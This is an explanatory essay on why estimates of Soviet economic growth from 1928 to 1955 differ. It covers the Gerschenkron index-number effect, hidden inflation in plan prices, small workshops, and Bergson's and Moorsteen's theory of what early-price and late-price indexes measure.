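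Relative prices kept changing after 1937. Moorsteen's estimate of machinery growth between 1928 and 1937 falls from 8.9 times at 1937 prices to 5.5 times at 1955 prices. An index that Moorsteen and Norman Kaplan built on the same data gives 6.0 times at 1950 prices. Each calculation uses the same quantities for 1928 and 1937, so the machines whose output grew most before 1937 must have kept getting relatively cheaper afterwards. The choice of prices has little effect on measured growth from 1937 to 1955, which is between 3.3 and 3.5 times at 1928, 1937 or 1955 prices.

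Gerschenkron's dollar index figure of 5.25 times is close to Moorsteen's result at 1955 Soviet prices and far below the results at 1928 or 1937 Soviet prices. American factories were already mass-producing vehicles in 1939, so American prices that year may have resembled Soviet prices many years later. But Gerschenkron and Moorsteen used different samples of machines, so part of the agreement could be luck.

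Nutter's broad index of civilian industry is an exception to the pattern. Its late-to-early ratio was still 0.85 in 1937 and fell to 0.67 by 1955, so more than half of the proportional gap opened after 1937. The employment weights are probably responsible. Intermediate products in that index grew 3.0 times between 1937 and 1955 with 1928 weights and 2.4 times with 1955 weights. In the separate index of industrial materials, where both sets of weights are prices, the figures are 2.6 and 2.5. Finished goods, which also have prices for both years, had a ratio of 0.82 in 1937 and 0.73 in 1955, so nearly two-thirds of their gap opened in the first nine of the twenty-seven years.

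### Nutter's moving weights

Nutter's preferred index used what he called moving weights, but they moved only once, unlike the prices in a chained index. He used 1928 weights for every year up to 1937 and 1955 weights for every year from 1940. Between 1937 and 1940, he took the geometric mean of the two results.

The moving-weight index therefore equals the 1928-weight index in 1937, with growth of 2.61 times for civilian industry and 11.4 times for machinery. With 1955 weights, machinery had grown only 3.9 times by 1937. If Nutter had used the geometric mean for 1928–37 instead of 1937–40, his figure for machinery would have been 6.6 times.

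Nutter's moving-weight index also carries the early growth into every later figure, because it multiplies growth after 1937 by growth before 1937. In this index, machinery output in 1955 is 20.9 times its 1927/28 level. This is much closer to the 24.4 he found with 1928 weights than to the 6.9 he found with 1955 weights, and well above the Fisher index of 13.0.

For civilian industry as a whole, the method appears to work much better. The moving-weight index and the Fisher index both come to about 5.6 in 1955. They agree largely because machinery had so little weight in the total in 1928, and because the broad index's gap opened mostly after 1937, when Nutter had begun to change his weights. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that moving weights corrected for the Gerschenkron effect in the 1930s.

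Harrison uses Moorsteen's three price lists to calculate Fisher indexes for machinery. The index for 1937 is 12.6 times the 1927/28 level. The index for 1955 is 33 times the 1928 level when the two years are compared directly, but 43 times when the change from 1928 to 1937 is multiplied by the change from 1937 to 1955.

The direct comparison is lower because it applies 1955 prices to the growth of the 1930s, when tractors and trucks were worth more relative to other machines than in 1955. The two-step version values that growth at the prices of 1928 and 1937 only. Harrison prefers the two-step version because it uses more information, which seems right for a period when prices changed this much. Even so, adding a single intermediate year changes the measured growth of Soviet machinery by almost a third.

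## How much of the official Soviet growth figure does it explain?

Official Soviet statistics put national income in 1937 at 3.86 times its 1928 level. Bergson's figures are 2.75 times at early costs and 1.62 times at late costs. If 1.62 is the right figure, using early costs accounts for a factor of 1.70 in the official exaggeration, and the difference between Bergson's early-cost figure and the official one accounts for the remaining factor of 1.40.

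Because the parts multiply, we can compare their sizes using logarithms. The full ratio between 3.86 and 1.62 is 2.38, and the logarithm of 1.70 is 61 percent of the logarithm of 2.38. By this measure, the Gerschenkron effect explains about three-fifths of the gap.

The share explained by the choice of price year depends on which growth figure one takes as correct. Measured against the Fisher index of Bergson's two estimates, 2.11, the official figure's gap is smaller, and the choice of year explains 44 percent of it. If Bergson's estimate at early-year costs is correct, the choice of year explains none of the gap, and the official figure is 40 percent too high for some other reason.

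Another difference is that the official figure measures net material product, which leaves out most services, while Bergson's measures gross national product, which includes them. If services grew more slowly than goods, the official figure would be higher even with perfect prices. The 40 percent therefore doesn't measure only hidden inflation (price increases that statisticians record as growth in real output).

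### Small workshops and double counting

Official figures for industry have a further fault, because the 1928 total left out small workshops. At that time rural households and artisans still made much of the country's processed food, clothing, shoes and wooden goods. Factories took over a large part of this work in the following years, so the statistics counted the new factory output but not the workshop output that it replaced. Harrison corrects for this by raising the 1928 base by 21.5 percent, which lowers official industrial growth between 1928 and 1937 from 4.46 times to 3.67 times. (If the 21.5 percent is the workshops' share of a total that includes them, the corrected figure should be about 3.5.)

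*Official Soviet Data on Industrial Production* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) notes that double counting arose because Soviet statisticians measured industrial output by gross value. They added up the full value of everything that left each factory, including the materials it had bought from other factories. Suppose a tractor is worth 100 and its engine 40. If one factory makes both, gross output is 100. If a separate factory makes the engine, gross output is 140, although the country has still produced only one tractor.

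Splitting production among more factories therefore raised measured growth. But Harrison (1997) explains in *Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950* that double counting could also lower it, because gross value gives extra weight to intermediate products such as steel, and Soviet output of these grew more slowly than output of finished goods. The net effect could be positive or negative. Double counting should matter less for national income, because statisticians calculated it by subtracting the materials that producers used up.

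The table divides the 1937 gap for industry the same way as the gap for national income, using Nutter's indexes as the benchmark.

| Measure of industrial output | Growth, 1928–37 (times) | Share of the gap that this step explains |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 4.46 | |
| Official figure with small workshops in the 1928 base | 3.67 | 28% |
| Nutter, all industry, 1928 weights | 2.79 | 39% |
| Nutter, civilian industry, 1928 weights | 2.61 | 10% |
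| Nutter, civilian industry, 1955 weights | 2.22 | 23% |

The choice of price year explains less than a quarter of the gap for industry, and the missing workshops explain slightly more. The largest share, 39 percent, comes from hidden inflation, double counting and any other differences in data or method together. The Gerschenkron effect therefore explains the official figure for national income much better than the one for industry.

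### Did Soviet officials invent the figures?

Most Western specialists thought that Soviet statisticians did not deliberately exaggerate production. Colin Clark argued in 1939 that statisticians who wanted to do so would have hidden the fall in farm output between 1929 and 1932, which the Soviet statisticians had published. Harrison adds that the published figures understated the fall, because the authorities had switched, without saying so, from measuring the grain in the barn to measuring the crop standing in the field.

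Better evidence came from a statistical annex to the Soviet economic plan for 1941, which German forces captured during the war and the Americans later captured from them. It was marked "not for publication", yet its targets did not differ significantly from those the government had announced. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, take this as the most direct evidence that the government did not keep a separate set of statistics for its own use, though the comparison covers targets and not actual output.

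Nutter and his colleagues also found that the figures for physical output were consistent with one another. Output of iron ore, coke, pig iron and steel rose at roughly the same rate, and the differences had good reasons. Ore output, for example, rose faster than pig iron output because the quality of the ore was declining.

The official index of total industrial production did not fit so well. It showed Soviet industry growing 27-fold between 1913 and 1955, while American industry grew 4.7-fold. Soviet output was about 14 percent of the American level in 1913, so these growth rates would put it at about 80 percent in 1955, but Soviet spokesmen claimed only 36 percent. This suggests that the main fault lay in how officials combined the output figures for different goods, not in the tonnages they started from.

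Managers also padded the tonnages, because their rewards depended on output. Many counted defective goods. In the 1930s, makers of power equipment commonly recorded a steam turbine as complete when they had finished only an auxiliary part, such as its condenser pump. But Western economists built their own estimates from the same physical data, so this padding cannot explain much of the gap between their figures and the official ones, though both may be too high because of it. Nutter and colleagues believed it exaggerated growth since 1928 but could not estimate by how much.

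The Soviet archives later let historians check the Western view. Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *The Soviet economy*, found a few outright lies. The government falsified defense spending in its published budgets from 1931 to 1935, at the time of the World Disarmament Conference. Stalin accepted a total for the 1939 census that was 2 to 3 million higher than the results justified. In the decade or so that the historians studied, the government never reported a harvest honestly to the public.

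According to Davies and his colleagues, it was unusual for the leaders to know the truth and order a lie. They did not need to invent a figure, because their statistical method already exaggerated growth. On the growth of production, the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) was as likely to be misinformed as the public. The leaders still bear some blame, because they had several chances to improve the statistics and usually turned them down.

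### How plan prices hid inflation

Planners set many production targets in rubles, and prices were rising fast, so a manager could have met a target by charging more instead of producing more. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) uses Soviet archives to show how planners tried to prevent this by measuring output at 1926/27 prices. A standard loaf of bread counted for the same number of rubles every year, whatever it sold for.

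As Gerschenkron had pointed out, new products entered the official figure at prices raised by later inflation and by the high cost of the first few units. In the early years, factories valued a new product at either its price at the start of mass production or its average price over the first three months. This plan price stayed the same as costs fell, so a factory that learned to make a machine for half the original cost still got full credit for each one. It could therefore meet its target with less effort by making more of its newer products.

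Planners could not keep track of all these prices. In 1934 alone they approved more than 39,000, including about 17,000 for machinery. An official document from that year compared plan prices with foreign ones. Plan prices for metal products as a whole were 1.54 times American prices of 1926/27, but those for new products were at least four or five times import prices. For farm machinery, which factories were already mass-producing, the ratio was no more than 1.3. Some of the difference may be genuine, since complex goods tend to be relatively expensive in less developed countries.

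By 1935 the plan prices of different industries reflected very different amounts of inflation. Heavy industry's output at plan prices was worth 98 percent of its value at current wholesale prices, compared with 47 percent for light industry and 40 percent for food. Most food and clothing still had plan prices close to those of 1926/27, while heavy industry made many new products whose plan prices came from later years.

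Planners tried to fix this in 1935. For each new product, a factory now had to find a similar existing one, work out how much its price had risen since 1926/27, and reduce the new product's plan price accordingly. But the factory chose the comparison product. If it picked one it had introduced in 1934, with a plan price from that year, there was hardly any inflation to remove.

Officials also decided that revisions to existing plan prices should not normally change the value of a ministry's total output by more than 1 percent, because they did not want to revise growth figures already published. This limit stopped them from lowering the inflated prices of products introduced since 1928. It also stopped factories from using the reform to raise prices, as some Western economists had suspected they did. The total value of industrial output at plan prices fell from 68 percent of its value at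 current prices in 1935 to 57 percent in 1936, partly because the government raised wholesale prices.

Probably no one designed plan prices to hide inflation. Harrison cites the economist Alec Nove's point that the first five-year plan had expected prices to fall. But the planners later recognized the problem and criticized it in their own documents. They abandoned 1926/27 prices at the end of 1950, then brought back a similar system in 1953 using 1952 prices.

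The same kind of error continued for decades. Smirnov, in *Economic Fluctuations in Russia (from the late 1920s to 2015)*, explains that official statisticians compared prices only for unchanged products. A factory could alter a product slightly and get permission for a higher price, which the statisticians never compared with the old one. In the Russian republic, official industrial output rose fivefold between 1960 and 1990, while an average of independent indexes rose 2.5-fold. The official figures were still useful for dating booms and slowdowns, because their yearly growth rates moved closely with the independent ones.

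### An old good and a new one

Harrison uses a model with two goods and three periods to show what was wrong with plan prices. Factories make the same amount of an old good in every period. A new good is not on sale in the first period, is made in small numbers in the second, and is mass-produced in the third. Here is a version with invented numbers.

| Period | Units of cloth made | Price of a unit of cloth | Tractors made | Price of a tractor |
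|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 100 | 1 | 0 | (60) |
| Pilot production | 100 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| Mass production | 100 | 3 | 10 | 60 |

The 60 in brackets is the choke price, the price in units of cloth at which demand for tractors in the base year would have fallen to zero. Economists use it because a good that nobody buys has no market price. A tractor is worth 40 units of cloth in pilot production and 20 in mass production. The choke price must be higher than the pilot price because someone bought a tractor at the pilot price.

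Growth between the base year and mass production depends on how much each of the ten tractors counts for:

- Soviet method: 9.0, with a tractor at its pilot price of 80 and cloth at 1
- early-price index: 7.0, with a tractor at its choke price of 60 and cloth at 1
- chained index: 5.0, with a tractor at the 40 units of cloth it was worth in pilot production
- late-price index: 3.0, with a tractor at 60 and cloth at 3

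In this example, the Gerschenkron effect is the difference between 3.0 and 7.0, and the Soviet method adds the difference between 7.0 and 9.0. In practice, nobody can calculate the 7.0 because nobody observes the choke price.

The Soviet method does not always give the highest figure. If the price of cloth had risen by only a quarter before pilot production, the tractor would have entered at 50 and the Soviet figure would have been 6.0, below the early-price index. The Soviet method overstates growth relative to that index only if inflation outweighs the fall from the choke price to the pilot price. Peter Wiles, a British critic of Soviet statistics, therefore remarked that Soviet statisticians who overpriced new goods "did better than they knew".

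Harrison instead defines hidden inflation by comparison with a chained index, because statisticians can calculate one. Let x be the number of tractors per unit of cloth, r the price of a tractor in units of cloth at the pilot stage, and p the price of cloth at that stage (with a base-year price of 1). The chained index is 1 + rx and the Soviet index is 1 + prx. By this standard, any general inflation before the pilot stage (p > 1) makes the Soviet figure too high.

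Falling costs add to the error later. Suppose that tractor output doubles again, to 20. The chained index now counts a tractor as 20 units of cloth and rises by 67 percent, from 5.0 to 8.3. The Soviet index still counts it as 80 and rises by 89 percent, from 9.0 to 17.0. If the 1935 reform had worked perfectly, it would have cut the tractor's plan price to 40, and the Soviet index would have risen by 80 percent, from 5.0 to 9.0. The reform dealt with general inflation but not with the high cost of the first few units.

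### How much inflation did they hide?

Harrison estimates that hidden inflation in Soviet industry as a whole totaled between 150 and 200 percent from 1928 to 1955. After he corrects for small workshops, the official figures show 17-fold growth. He compares this with two Western estimates, 5.8-fold for civilian industry at 1950 prices and 6.7-fold for all industry at 1937 costs. The corrected official figure is 2.9 times the lower estimate and 2.5 times the higher one, which implies hidden inflation of roughly 3.5 to 4 percent a year.

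This is a residual, so it includes any net effect of double counting. It also includes some of the Gerschenkron effect, because both Western estimates use later prices than the official figures do. That part is probably modest. Nutter's index with 1928 weights shows 6.8-fold growth, and the official figure is 2.5 times as high, so early prices alone fall far short of explaining the official claim for industry.

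Machinery had the most new products, so it should have had the most hidden inflation, but it seems to have had little or none before 1937. Harrison calls this the Moorsteen paradox, after the economist whose estimates revealed it, and credits the historian R. W. Davies with posing it. When small workshops are included in the 1928 base, official machinery output in 1937 was 10.2 times its 1928 level. That is less than the Fisher index of 12.6 from Moorsteen's estimates, even though the official figure includes military machinery.

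Nutter's machinery index at 1928 prices, which grew 11.4 times, also supports the result. But the result depends on the choice of prices. The official figure is higher than Moorsteen's 8.9 at 1937 prices and about twice Gerschenkron's dollar index of 5.25.

Part of Harrison's solution is that machinery prices, weighted by 1937 output, were falling, so a machine that entered the plan at a 1934 price added little inflation to the figures. Consumer goods industries introduced fewer new products, but their prices kept rising, so each new product added more inflation.

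This explains the difference between industries, but hidden inflation was probably also greater in total output than in any one industry. Harrison attributes that to the industries' weights in the total. In 1937 the heavy, defense and machine-building industries accounted for 50 percent of industrial output at plan prices, but only 35 percent at wholesale prices. If these industries then grew 20 percent in a year and all others grew 5 percent, total growth would be 12.5 percent with the plan-price weights and about 10.3 percent with the wholesale-price weights. The totals would differ even if the figure for every industry were accurate.

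Gerschenkron was therefore right in 1947 that the prices of new machines inflated the Soviet totals, but by 1937 they had done so mainly by giving machinery too much weight rather than by exaggerating its growth.

The war provides a check on this explanation because weapons prices fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943, as factories moved to mass production. Weapons already in production kept their high prewar plan prices, while new models entered at the lower wartime prices and so counted for too little. At the peak in 1944, official defense output was 3.1 times its 1940 level, compared with 3.9 times in an independent estimate at prewar prices. The rules that exaggerated growth when prices rose therefore understated it when prices fell. This is evidence against deliberate invention, since a government inventing its figures would hardly have understated its weapons production.

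Hidden inflation eventually affected the machinery figures too. By 1955 the official figure for machinery was 86 times the 1928 level, compared with 33 or 43 times in Harrison's two Fisher indexes. That implies hidden inflation of 100 to 160 percent. All of it occurred after 1937, and perhaps all of it after the war, when machinery prices began to rise.

### Khanin's case for lower growth

Grigorii Khanin became well known in 1987, when he and V. Seliunin attacked the official Soviet growth rates in the journal *Novyi mir*. He thought most Western economists had also overestimated Soviet growth. He estimated that Soviet material national income rose by only about 50 percent between 1928 and 1941. Bergson estimated that gross national product, at 1937 costs, rose by 97 percent between 1928 and 1940.

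According to Harrison, Khanin preferred the Western studies of the 1950s to the more elaborate ones of the 1960s. The earlier authors had less data and simpler methods, but Khanin believed they had better economic intuition and that their lower growth rates showed it. Wiles and Nove had similar doubts about the later studies, which they thought used quantity and sophistication to make up for poor data.

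Harrison replies that a low estimate is not necessarily a careful one. Western statisticians tended to treat an improved machine as equivalent to the one it replaced and to count any extra cost as inflation, which made growth look too slow. Harrison attributes the lower growth rates found by Nutter and by Hodgman, who followed only 23 machinery products, to this error. Moorsteen's more detailed study was less affected by it.

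Harrison's argument is stronger for machinery, because he can identify the error that made the earlier estimates too low. Khanin's general suspicion of the data is harder to dismiss, since a more elaborate method cannot correct for output that factories reported but never produced.

The figures that Harrison collects also complicate the contrast between low early studies and high later ones. For civilian industry in 1937, Hodgman and Francis Seton, both writing in the 1950s, found growth of 3.7 and 3.8 times. The later estimates by Nutter and by Kaplan and Moorsteen are between 2.2 and 2.6. (Hodgman's figure is high partly because he covered only large-scale industry and so missed the decline of small workshops.)

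Khanin estimated that industrial output in 1940 was 3.46 times its 1928 level, higher than Nutter's 3.12 and Moorsteen and Raymond Powell's 3.18. His low estimate of national income must therefore come from the rest of the economy, or from differences in what he counted and how he weighted it.

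## Which year's prices give the right growth rate?

Even with perfect data, Bergson would have had two growth rates for 1928–37, 11.9 percent a year at early costs and 5.5 percent at late costs. Which is right depends on what one wants to measure. In *The Valuation of the Social Income* (1940), the British economist John Hicks asked whether the prices in a national total matter in themselves or represent something else. They might represent marginal utility, which is what one more unit is worth to its user, or marginal cost, which is what one more unit costs to make.

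A dispute about taxes led Hicks to this question. Colin Clark added indirect taxes to his figure for national income, and another statistician, Arthur Bowley, thought he should not. Suppose a shirt takes 60 worth of resources to make and carries a tax of 40. The last buyer values it at about 100. A measure of welfare should therefore count the shirt at 100, and a measure of production potential (how much of a given mix of goods an economy could make with its resources and technology) at 60.

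Bergson (1972) made the same distinction between welfare and production potential in *The Comparative National Income of the USSR and the United States*, and chose to measure production potential. Western interest in Soviet national income had begun with the Soviet Union's military potential, which depends on what an economy can produce. The choice also affects how to interpret the Gerschenkron effect, because early-price and late-price indexes each err in opposite directions when used to measure welfare and production potential.

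### Growth in living standards

The Russian economist Alexander Konüs worked out the theory for a single consumer in 1924. Diewert (2021) proves the results for price indexes in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, and the same reasoning applies to quantities.

A hypothetical consumer buys only bread and sugar, and her satisfaction depends on the number of loaves multiplied by the kilograms of sugar. She therefore spends half of any income on each. Her income is 80 in both years, but sugar becomes much cheaper.

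| | Loaves of bread | Price of a loaf | Kilograms of sugar | Price of a kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Year 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 |

At early prices, what she bought in year 1 would have cost 200, so her consumption has grown 2.5 times. But in year 0 she could have been equally satisfied with 160, by buying 80 loaves and 20 kilograms of sugar (80 × 20 and 40 × 40 are both 1,600). Her gain is therefore equivalent to a doubling of income. The early-price index overstates her gain because it applies the old, high price to sugar she would not have bought at that price.

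At late prices, what she bought in year 0 costs 50 and what she buys now costs 80, so her measured consumption has grown 1.6 times. But she could now match her old standard of living for 40, by buying 20 loaves and 20 kilograms of sugar. She spends twice that, so the late-price index understates her gain. The Fisher index, √(2.5 × 1.6), happens to give exactly 2.

Each error has the same direction whatever the numbers are. At early prices, the late goods cost at least as much as the cheapest way of reaching the late standard of living. At late prices, the early goods cost at least as much as the cheapest way of reaching the early standard.

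The true gain is certain to lie between the two indexes only if the consumer wants to buy things in the same proportions whatever her income. If she wanted relatively more sugar as she grew richer, her gain at early prices would differ from her gain at late prices, and each index would set a limit on only one of them. Konüs partly solved this problem for price indexes by proving that, for some standard of living between the early and the late one, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two standard indexes.

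The argument also assumes that her tastes stay the same and that she can buy what she wants at the listed prices. Diewert concedes that households may not be consistent, but notes that they tend to buy more of what has become cheaper. In the Soviet Union, the second assumption was the bigger problem. According to Bergson, goods were chronically short relative to demand even in 1955. Someone who buys boots because the shop has no shoes reveals little about what either is worth to them. A family that had moved from a village to a city might also have needed different goods, regardless of price.

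A national total does not reflect the choices of a single consumer. Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, showed that an index of national income cannot establish that one situation offers better possibilities than another for everyone, however the gains are shared out. According to *Individual Well Being and Social Welfare*, total consumption can be treated as one person's only if the government can redistribute income at will without affecting how people behave and the existing distribution is already the best one for society.

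Much of the growth in Soviet output was in machinery, which households did not buy. The welfare argument applies most naturally to consumer goods, and their growth in Nutter's index was almost the same whichever year's prices were used. The dispute over the Soviet growth rate was therefore mostly about production potential.

### Growth in production potential

Moorsteen's *On Measuring Productive Potential and Relative Efficiency* (1961) supplied the theory that Bergson used for production and discussed in his 1961 book on Soviet national income. The theory treats growth as a rise in the capacity to make a fixed mix of goods. The rate can differ from one mix to another, so an economy may have several correct growth rates at once.

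Suppose an economy makes only tractors and cloth. Its production frontier is a curve showing the combinations of the two it can produce when it uses its resources fully. With tractors on the horizontal axis and cloth on the vertical, the curve slopes downward because making more tractors means making less cloth. Economists usually draw it bulging away from the origin because the first workers to move from weaving are those best suited to making tractors. The first extra tractors therefore reduce cloth output only a little, and later ones reduce it more.

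All the combinations worth the same as actual output at that year's prices lie on a straight line. If relative prices match relative marginal costs, this line just touches the frontier at the combination the economy actually makes. Because the frontier bulges outward, everything else the economy could make lies on or below the line. No feasible combination is therefore worth more than actual output at that year's prices, which is the only fact the rest of the argument uses.

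The country in the tractor-and-cloth example made 10 tractors and 1,000 units of cloth in year 0, and 80 tractors and 1,200 units of cloth in year 1. Suppose that in year 0 it had tried to make the two goods in year 1's proportions. Its output could not have been worth more than 2,000 at early prices, the value of what it actually made. Year 1's output is worth 9,200 at those prices, so the country could have made at most 22 percent of it, or about 17 tractors and 261 units of cloth. Its capacity to make year 1's mix therefore grew at least 9,200 ÷ 2,000, or 4.6 times, which is the early-price index.

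Suppose instead that in year 1 the country had gone back to year 0's proportions. At late prices, year 0's output is worth 1,250, and nothing the country could make in year 1 was worth more than 3,200. It could have made year 0's output at most 2.56 times over, which is the late-price index. In general:

- growth in capacity to make the late mix ≥ early-price index
- growth in capacity to make the early mix ≤ late-price index

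Both limits are exact if the frontier is a straight line, so that making one more tractor always means giving up the same amount of cloth. If the frontier bulges outward, the two growth rates are further apart. For example, the prices and quantities of year 0 fit a quarter-ellipse that runs from 14 tractors and no cloth to 1,414 units of cloth and no tractors. A similar curve for year 1 runs from 101 tractors to 1,960 units of cloth.

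| Mix of goods | Tractors per 1,000 units of cloth | Capacity growth, straight frontiers | Capacity growth, elliptical frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0's | 10 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Year 1's | 67 | 4.60 | 5.72 |

With the elliptical frontiers, the early-price index of 4.6 understates growth in the capacity to make the late mix, and the late-price index of 2.56 overstates growth in the capacity to make the early mix. Economists who call early-price indexes biased upward are relying, knowingly or not, on consumer theory. In producer theory, an early-price index is a lower bound on growth in the capacity to make the late mix.

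On this reading, Bergson's estimates mean that Soviet capacity to produce the 1937 mix of goods rose by a factor of at least 2.75 in nine years, while capacity to produce the 1928 mix rose by a factor of at most 1.62. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different mixes of goods. A planner who wanted tractors and guns had good reason to care about the 2.75, but the 1.62 was the right figure for judging whether the country could now supply far more of what it had made in 1928.

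Moorsteen's theory also explains why the gap reflects uneven progress. If the frontier had moved outward in the same proportion everywhere, capacity would have grown at the same rate for every mix of goods. That rate would have been at least as high as the early-price index and no higher than the late-price index, so the early-price index could not have exceeded the late-price index. Under Moorsteen's assumptions, a Gerschenkron effect can therefore occur only if capacity grew more for some mixes than for others.

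Bergson noted that the frontier must bulge outward, or at least not curve inward very much. Mass production puts this condition in doubt. The early price of a tractor might be high only because workshops made tractors in small numbers. Suppose a single large factory would have let the country make 20 tractors and 300 units of cloth in year 0, a quarter of its output in year 1. The country's capacity to make the late mix would then have grown only fourfold, less than the supposed minimum of 4.6.

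This objection applies to the Soviet Union if its engineers and workers could already have run such a factory in 1928. In that case, tractor costs fell because the scale of production changed, and early prices overstate the gain in capacity. If they first had to learn how, the gain was real. The price and output figures are not enough to determine which was the case.

### Did Soviet prices measure costs?

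Even if the frontier has the right shape, a statistician can't use it when prices don't match costs. This problem can also arise outside planned economies. The IMF's *Producer Price Index Manual* notes that a business may report prices its head office has set for transfers between branches, and that these may bear little relation to market prices. The manual then sets this problem aside and assumes representative market prices. Bergson could not make that assumption for the Soviet Union, because officials set prices for most of the economy.

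He tried to correct the prices instead. To calculate his adjusted factor cost, he started with the ruble prices charged, subtracted the turnover tax (a sales tax that made up much of the retail price of many consumer goods) and added subsidies. According to Rosefielde, he also replaced the profits in official prices with a charge for the use of capital. He wanted each price to cover only the labor and capital used to make the good.

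In Bergson's accounts for 1955, subtracting taxes and adding subsidies reduced the value of household consumption by 28 percent but that of investment by only 3 percent. This raised investment's share of national product from 22 to 26 percent, giving more weight to machinery and construction and less to the taxed goods. But using these adjusted rubles instead of actual ones raised Soviet output in 1955 only from 26.3 to 27.5 percent of the American level.

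Bergson admitted that even adjusted rubles were "rather remote" from the factor cost of economic theory. He preferred them to unadjusted prices as a practical expedient.

One weakness was the valuation of farm labor. Wages measure what workers could produce elsewhere only if similar workers earn similar amounts in different industries. In 1955 the typical Soviet farm worker earned 55 percent of the average industrial wage. Lower skills and cheaper rural living explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Undervaluing farm labor would give too little weight to a slow-growing sector and so overstate the economy's growth.

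A deeper problem was that the output mix might not reflect what households wanted. In a competitive market, prices bring what buyers are willing to pay into line with costs, but Soviet planners could order steel when households would have preferred shoes. Bergson responded by appealing to planners' preferences. If planners allocated resources sensibly in pursuit of their own aims, the economy could be on its production frontier even though households wanted something else. Adjusted factor cost could then approximate the rate at which the economy could give up one good to produce more of another. Bergson later acknowledged doubts about the concept, but according to Rosefielde he kept arguing that his prices measured this rate on average.

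Rosefielde rejects that claim. He points out that removing sales taxes is ordinary practice in national accounting and does nothing special to correct Soviet prices, and that replacing official profit with a charge for capital does not turn prices set by decree into true production costs. His logic is sound, because a tractor factory's recorded costs depend on what it paid for steel. If officials set the price of steel too low, the tractor will look too cheap even after Bergson has corrected the tax and profit in the tractor's own price.

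How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. In the invented country, a tractor's early price is 100. Correcting that price lowers the early-price index from 4.6 to 3.5 if the tractor's true marginal cost was 50, and raises it to 5.7 if the true cost was 200. No one can tell from the published prices how large the Soviet errors were, or even whether most prices were above or below marginal cost.

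Foreign trade offers a partial test. Relative to food, machinery was cheaper in the Soviet Union than in Italy or even the United States. In a comment printed with Bergson's 1972 study, Rush Greenslade of the CIA argued that a country with such cheap machines should have exported a lot of them. But in 1955 the Soviet Union bought far more machinery from the West than it sold there. Greenslade blamed poor durability, a lack of spare parts and repair services, and factories that would not adapt equipment to a customer's needs.

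Bergson thought the odd prices might often reflect real scarcities in an economy built to favor machines over food. He could be right, and statisticians could still have overestimated the machines' quality, because a machine's low price can reflect a low production cost even when the machine is a poor buy.

Greenslade did not think that production potential could be separated from usefulness. He calculated that between 1955 and 1968 Soviet factories made about $41 billion worth of farm equipment other than tractors, in 1955 dollars, and that American factories made less than half as much. Yet American farms got much more work out of their machines. Building many unreliable harvesters shows a capacity to make harvesters, but a much smaller capacity to harvest grain.

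Greenslade also doubted that the Soviet economy could have changed its mix of output as the theory supposes. Planners moved resources by administrative order, investment projects took much longer to complete than in the West, and studies found that Soviet industry could not easily substitute capital for labor. He thought the economy was far inside its technical frontier. Bergson partly allowed for this with a "feasibility locus", the combinations of goods the economy could produce with its existing institutions. This doesn't require perfect efficiency, but it still requires prices to match the rates at which the economy could switch from producing one good to another. Greenslade saw no reason to expect this match when officials or factories set the prices.

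Greenslade was discussing a comparison between two countries, but his criticism applies equally to comparisons between two years in one country. Moorsteen's theory shows what the early-price and late-price figures would mean if Soviet prices were good enough. Bergson's 2.75 and 1.62 are therefore best read as rough indications that capacity grew much faster for the 1937 mix than for the 1928 mix, not as strict limits.

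### Bergson's verdict on Soviet productivity

The choice of prices affected estimates of Soviet productivity more than estimates of output. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is roughly output growth minus the growth of those inputs, so a small difference in output growth can determine whether measured productivity rises or falls.

Suppose that labor and capital together grew 6 percent a year from 1928 to 1937. If output grew 11.9 percent a year, Bergson's figure at early costs, productivity rose 5.9 percent a year. If output grew 5.5 percent a year, his figure at late costs, productivity fell 0.5 percent a year. The choice of prices would therefore determine whether planning looked like a success or a failure. A real calculation is less simple, because changing the price year can also change the weights on labor and capital.

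In the early 1950s, Bergson thought that Soviet statistics were reliable enough to use and that the merits of socialism were still an open question. By 1963 he had decided that the Soviet system was inherently less efficient than Western economies. Rosefielde thinks the main reason was Bergson's finding that productivity fell between 1928 and 1958 when he used factor costs of 1937 and 1955.

Soviet output growth from 1928 to 1937, measured at 1937 costs, is an upper limit on growth in the country's capacity to produce the 1928 mix of goods. If even this limit was below the growth of labor and capital, that is strong evidence that the country had become less efficient at producing that mix. But the calculation does not show that it had become less efficient at producing the 1937 mix, which was closer to what the planners wanted. Bergson's output figures are far more favorable to the Soviet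 system when measured at early costs.

In 1966, Bergson addressed part of this problem by arguing that rapid growth could be a sign of special efficiency only when judged by planners' preferences. By consumers' preferences, some of the growth was waste, because the government had made households save more than they wanted to. Even by the planners' standard, he added, efficiency depended on how close growth had come to what was possible. This argument supports his verdict better than productivity at 1937 costs alone, because it does not depend on treating one year's prices as correct.

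Bergson returned to the technical question in *Index Numbers and the Computation of Factor Productivity* (Bergson 1975). Following Moorsteen, he defined technical progress as a change in the capacity to make a standard mix of outputs from a standard mix of inputs. Any mix could be the standard, though he was most interested in those the economy had actually made and used. The correct formula depends on the shape of the frontier. Bergson found that the common practice of adding up outputs but taking a geometric average of inputs was right for one type of production function and only approximate for others.

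The source of the output data could also change the sign of productivity growth. In the CIA's estimates, which Rosefielde reproduces, Soviet productivity fell 0.3 percent a year in the 1960s and 0.6 percent a year in the 1970s. When he replaced the CIA's series for industrial output with the official one, productivity rose 2.4 percent a year from 1965 to 1970 and 0.5 percent a year from 1970 to 1975, and did not change from 1975 to 1980. The comparison shows that productivity estimates are sensitive to errors in the output data as well as to the choice of price year. It does not support the higher figures, because the official series probably contained hidden inflation.

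### Averages and chained indexes

If neither year's prices are a better choice, averaging is an obvious response. The IMF's *Axiomatic and Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory* traces this argument to Correa Moylan Walsh, who wrote in the early twentieth century that there was no reason to prefer either period's weights and that the proper answer was to combine them. The Fisher index combines them and treats the two years equally.

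For a consumer with fixed tastes, economic theory supports averaging the two indexes, because their errors have opposite signs. Diewert considers the Fisher index a good approximation to the true change in the cost of living when the early-weighted and late-weighted figures are "not too far apart". Gerschenkron's two figures for American machinery were far apart, so this condition supports his refusal to average them.

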